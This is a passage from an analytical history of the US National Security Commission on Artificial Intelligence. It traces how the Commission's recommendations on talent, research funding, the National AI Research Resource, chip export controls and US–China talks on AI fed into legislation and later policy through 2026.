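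The fourth judgment was meant to keep universities open to foreign collaboration. University leaders had asked for clearer guidance on which collaborations were risky, and the commissioners wanted the government to give universities declassified information and money for vetting. They advised concentrating scrutiny on research that could help China's military or intelligence services. They also took seriously the complaint that imprecise investigations made whole ethnic groups feel under suspicion.

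This was a sensible way to narrow the problem, but it did not address the hardest part. The commissioners themselves said China acquired most foreign AI technology legally, through purchases, investments, joint ventures and the education of its citizens abroad. Better policing of campuses would not have stopped that, and closing the legal routes would have damaged the openness they wanted to keep. They were still considering stricter visa checks for researchers with military ties, and ways for foreign graduates to stay.

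### International cooperation

NSCAI wanted a network of like-minded countries that would share data, coordinate research spending and exchange experts. Allied officials had told the commissioners they worried about fighting alongside American forces that increasingly relied on autonomous systems. The commissioners suggested starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already had agreements on sharing information. Working with NATO would be harder, because its 29 members would adopt AI at different speeds. Smaller members might specialize in one use of AI instead of buying expensive equipment such as fighter jets.

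NSCAI considered privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the chief obstacle to sharing data. As evidence, it cited a working paper which found that venture capital deals in European technology fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones after the law took effect. Because that finding is about investment, it provides little evidence on whether allied governments could pool data for defense.

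CSET thought the commissioners were too pessimistic here. Its reviewer argued that American and European approaches to privacy were converging and that the two sides largely shared the same goals, even if their laws would never be identical. But the argument relied partly on a prediction that the United States would probably pass a federal privacy law within a couple of years, so it depended on Congress as much as on the allies.

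They also differed over where to put a planned State Department bureau for cyberspace and emerging technology. NSCAI wanted it set up "without further delay" and placed under the officials who handle arms control. CSET preferred the economic side of the department, which oversaw science diplomacy, so that the bureau would weigh trade and human rights along with security. A bureau run by arms control specialists would probably treat AI first as a weapons problem.

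The commissioners were cautious about the talks they proposed with China and Russia, saying only that American diplomacy "should be open to possible cooperation". One idea was an agreement that no country would let AI authorize the launch of nuclear weapons. They did not know how to verify compliance. Checking what software does inside a secret command system is harder than counting missiles. NSCAI thought a shared understanding might still be worthwhile, which is reasonable because each side has its own reasons not to let a machine make that decision.

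On safety, the commissioners suggested starting with unofficial or semi-official meetings between American and Chinese researchers, which could identify uses of AI that carried unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control. The final judgment, about working with all nations in areas such as cancer treatment and disaster relief, was little more than a statement of goodwill.

### What could begin at once

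The full recommendations were not due until March 2021, and Federal Times noted that they might miss every budget before fiscal year 2023. Martijn Rasser, who reviewed the report for CNAS, found "a lot to like" but argued that officials had to start before then. His complaint was fair, though his review was partly an advertisement for CNAS's forthcoming blueprint.

Some of the advice needed no further study. Agencies could use their existing hiring powers, reward coding skills and buy office software. The administration could brief universities, set up the State Department bureau and encourage researchers to meet their Chinese counterparts. CSET was right to value these small steps, as most were cheap and easy to reverse. Existing law also allowed controls on chipmaking equipment, but they depended on agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. Congress would have to approve larger research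 budgets, higher limits for the Pentagon's research centers and major changes to immigration law.

In several other judgments, the commissioners named a problem without saying who should do what about it. They said that isolated projects needed leadership from above, that military data systems were inadequate and that universities lacked teachers. Some apparent proposals also recommended less than they seemed to. For example, the NSF had already launched a program to create a series of research institutes, which the commissioners cited as one model among several, but CSET's reviewer credited the Commission with proposing it.

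Schmidt and Work acknowledged that the report contained no shocking findings. They took this as a good sign because it showed broad agreement about what was wrong. People did agree, but officials who already knew that approvals took more than a year needed to know which ones they could drop.

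## From the Interim Report to the Final Report, law and later policy

Four months after the Interim Report, the commissioners began turning their judgments into draft legislation. Some of it became law almost word for word, though usually with changes that weakened it. Other policies that resemble the Commission's advice have no clear link to it.

### The quarterly memos

In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners explained that they were publishing in March because the president had just sent Congress a budget and committees were about to write the defense bill for fiscal year 2021.

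The memo had two appendices with no counterpart in the Interim Report. One listed sums by agency, down to $2.5 million for a short course for recruiters and hiring managers. The other contained draft legislation, which the Commission's staff had written mainly for the NDAA. The NDAA was a shrewd choice because Congress has passed one every year for six decades, whereas most separate bills never reach a vote.

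In 2019 the commissioners suggested treating coding like a foreign language. In the memo they estimated that a proficiency test would cost $3 million and the extra pay $5.5 million, and the draft text gave the Secretary of Defense a year to set up both. The list of amendments that the House Armed Services Committee (2020) considered in July includes one from Representative Jackie Speier with the same title as the Commission's draft section, "Measuring and Incentivizing Programming Proficiency". A version of the section was included in the final law.

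The commissioners issued a second memo in July and a third in October. The third alone contained 66 recommendations.

### What Congress enacted

Two other amendments on the July list, sponsored by James Langevin and Elise Stefanik, mention the Commission by name. Langevin and Stefanik were the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for emerging threats. At a September hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Langevin counted 11 provisions in the House bill that came from the first memo, most of them about the workforce. Stefanik, who had some stake in the Commission's success because she had introduced the 2018 bill to create such a commission, called this "truly a remarkable achievement". Both were describing the House's version, not the final law.

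Comparing the Commission's draft with the law enacted in January 2021 is a better test. The defense provisions are in the U.S. Congress's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), and the research provisions are in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020).

| Subject | What the Commission proposed in March 2020 | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center | The director reports to the Secretary of Defense, who may delegate this only to the Deputy Secretary | The director reports to the Deputy Secretary for two years, and for longer only if the Deputy Secretary chooses |
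| Steering committee on emerging technology | A required committee, with two Pentagon leaders and one intelligence leader as joint chairs | The Secretary "may" create a committee of Pentagon officials; the provision ends in October 2024 |
| Expertise for buying AI responsibly | The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security and the FBI each assess their own | Only the Pentagon has to |
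| Shared computing for researchers | A task force, then a five-year pilot | A task force |

The director of the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office for spreading AI through the armed forces, had reported to the department's chief information officer, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The commissioners wanted someone more powerful in charge, and for two years Congress gave them most of what they asked for. The Pentagon merged the center into a larger digital and AI office in 2022. In August 2025 it placed that office under the under secretary for research and engineering, again putting a layer of management between the AI staff and the Deputy Secretary.

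The proposal for a steering committee was weakened more. Pentagon leaders had dissolved a similar panel in 2018, so the commissioners wanted a law that would protect the new one from changes of leadership. The committee lacks that protection because the Secretary can decline to create it.

The same law established a National AI Initiative, with a White House coordinating office and an advisory committee. The initiative's aims were similar to the Commission's, but it was a separate item on the July list, from Representative Kendra Horn, and the House also had a stand-alone bill for it. The task force on research computing is in this part of the law, although its wording came from the Commission.

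The evidence that the Interim Report influenced the following year's law is weaker. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* describes a pilot program for shared military data and courses on emerging technology that would become mandatory for all generals, admirals and senior civilian leaders within five years. Both fit the 2019 judgments on talent and data, but many other people were recommending the same things, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence.

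### The shared computing resource

The National AI Research Resource is the best example of the Commission's influence because nearly every step in its development can be traced. In 2019 the commissioners only noted that researchers needed access to cloud computing. By March 2020 they were arguing for that access on the grounds that AI research was splitting into "haves" in industry and "have nots" in universities. Companies owned most of the computing power and the large datasets.

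The Commission asked Congress for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. The resource would give researchers computing power, government data prepared for AI, and training in one place. A task force would take 180 days to decide who should own it, how to govern it, what it should offer and how to pay for it. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that 22 universities led by Stanford were calling for a similar "national research cloud" that month.

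The wording of the law, though, came from the Commission. Congress defined the resource as a system that gives researchers and students "access to compute resources, co-located with publicly-available, artificial intelligence-ready" datasets. The rest of the definition also follows the Commission staff's draft. The only real difference is that Congress changed "a cloud-based system" to "a system".

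Congress also told the task force to assess privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which the Commission's draft had not mentioned. It allowed about 18 months for the work instead of six and left out the pilot.

The task force finished in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years, which Congress did not provide. President Biden instead ordered the National Science Foundation to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. Government Executive (2026) reports that the partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that the pilot, which was due to expire in January 2026, is becoming permanent.

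In September 2026 the foundation announced an operations center that will run the resource's website, coordinate the organizations that supply computing, and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead it, with $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The Commission wanted much more for the first year alone, but this award pays for running the system, and the partners supply much of the computing.

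The resource therefore exists, but it depends partly on the companies whose advantage it was meant to offset. The gap has also grown. In 2020 the commissioners thought the computing for a leading model could cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Three years later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

### Research funding

The White House requested $973 million for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020, of which $654 million was for AI itself and $319 million was for related work in other programs. In March 2020 the commissioners asked Congress to roughly double this to $2 billion for fiscal year 2021. The largest increases would go to the National Science Foundation ($450 million) and the Department of Energy ($300 million).

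The commission had good reason to insist on new money for AI research. The White House had also promised to double AI research by 2022, but its budget would have cut total federal research funding by 9 percent. AI draws on mathematics and other sciences, so taking money from those fields to fund AI could have undermined AI research itself.

The Final Report went much further, recommending that spending double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Stanford's annual *AI Index* put actual spending at about $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2023, compared with the $4 billion the Commission had proposed for that year. The government came close to the Interim Report's target two years late and never began the yearly doubling recommended in the Final Report.

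### What changed in the Final Report

The Final Report kept the Interim Report's main argument and most of the advice that followed from it, including more research, better hiring, closer work with allies and controls on chipmaking equipment. At more than 700 pages, it was far more specific. The commissioners now proposed an academy to train technologists for government and a White House technology council, which they had first suggested in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). They described $40 billion for AI research as a modest down payment and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions on technology more broadly.

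The Final Report also called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready by 2025", with the data systems, software and basic training to use AI throughout their work. Some of the supporting targets were measurable, such as $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research, but readiness itself had no clear test. The deadline has passed, and officials could argue either way about whether they met it.

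The commission's language also hardened. In 2019 the vice chairman, Robert Work, had said that the commissioners tried not to keep a scorecard. By March 2020 they were writing of "efforts to win the AI competition". In September, Schmidt told the House subcommittee, "We want America to win", and called China a peer, no longer a "near peer". The October report said that whoever won in AI would have a chance "to win a much larger game". The Final Report's opening letter warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and half of the report was titled "Winning the Technology Competition".

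The commissioners first wrote of winning in the March memo. New evidence about China doesn't explain the change, because they wrote in the same memo that nothing they had learned since November changed their "basic analysis". They were by then trying to get bills through Congress, which may have encouraged blunter language.

The Final Report opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners doubted that anyone could verify one or that Russia and China would obey it. They thought such weapons could be lawful if engineers had tested them properly and a human commander had authorized their use. This was looser than the "rule of human in the loop" that Schmidt had described to the House. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an officer can meet that standard without approving each shot.

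### Chip controls

The commission's position on chips became more precise with each document. In July 2020, NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* identified extreme ultraviolet and argon fluoride immersion lithography equipment as the most important machines. The commissioners wanted the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep both types from China, but added that export controls could not replace investment at home.

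The Final Report recommended that the three governments refuse such exports by default. It was more lenient about finished AI chips, mainly recommending that sellers check and report how Chinese buyers would use them.

The Commerce Department went further on 7 October 2022, when it restricted advanced AI chips as well as the equipment to make them and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. It also acted alone, before Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023 and Dutch controls on immersion lithography machines followed that September.

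The commissioners had warned that export controls by one country would achieve little, and the United States did need its allies. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on foreign machines in the months before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. But the commissioners had not considered that moving first might help persuade the allies to follow. The United States had already accepted the cost to its own companies when it asked Japan and the Netherlands to do the same.

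The Commission's influence on these rules is harder to trace than its influence on the NDAA, because the Commerce Department did not copy a published draft. Jason Matheny, the commissioner who had directed CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House until a few months before the rules came out. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's 2019 brief on chip controls, joined the National Security Council staff. Some influence is therefore likely, but others in government had been pushing for tighter controls since the first Trump administration.

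Few people noticed in 2019 that the case for controlling hardware had a gap. Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centers over the internet and train models on them without importing anything. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is much harder to police than the sale of a lithography machine the size of a bus, because officials have to find out who is using a data center and how much computing they do.

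### Talks with China

In 2019 the commissioners suggested an agreement that no country would let AI authorize a nuclear launch. In the Final Report they advised the United States to state publicly that only humans could make that decision and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

The United States and China later did something close to what the Commission had proposed. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the two governments' first talks devoted to AI, which ended without a joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join the statement, which, like the Commission's proposal, left the problem of verification unresolved. There is no sign that the proposal led to the statement, and the idea was fairly obvious.

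Talks expanded under President Trump. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement.

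A promise about all military decisions would go well beyond the promise about nuclear weapons, and neither government has explained what it would mean for a missile defense system that has seconds to react. The incident channel may be more useful because it requires each side only to share information, and it could help with the accidents and loss of control that the commissioners wanted the two countries to discuss.

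### After the Commission closed

Schmidt carried on the Commission's work after October 2021 through the Special Competitive Studies Project. Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's former executive director, became the project's president. Its board included Robert Work and Mac Thornberry, a former Republican leader on the House Armed Services Committee. Thornberry had supported the Commission's package in 2020, and the FY2021 NDAA is named after him.

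The project continues to publish advice on competing with China, but as a private nonprofit, it is exempt from the openness laws that a court applied to the Commission. The public therefore has less chance of finding out who shaped its advice. Officials are free to ignore that advice, as they were with the Commission's.

By July 2025, the language of winning had become official policy. The full title of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that month, begins "Winning the Race". Like the commissioners, the plan called for allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The commissioners had hoped to persuade allies, but the plan suggested tariffs and other pressure on those that refused.

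The Action Plan also supported the shared computing resource. When the NSF invited bids to run the operations center, it credited the recommendation to the plan. The Commission had included the resource in its first memo five years earlier.
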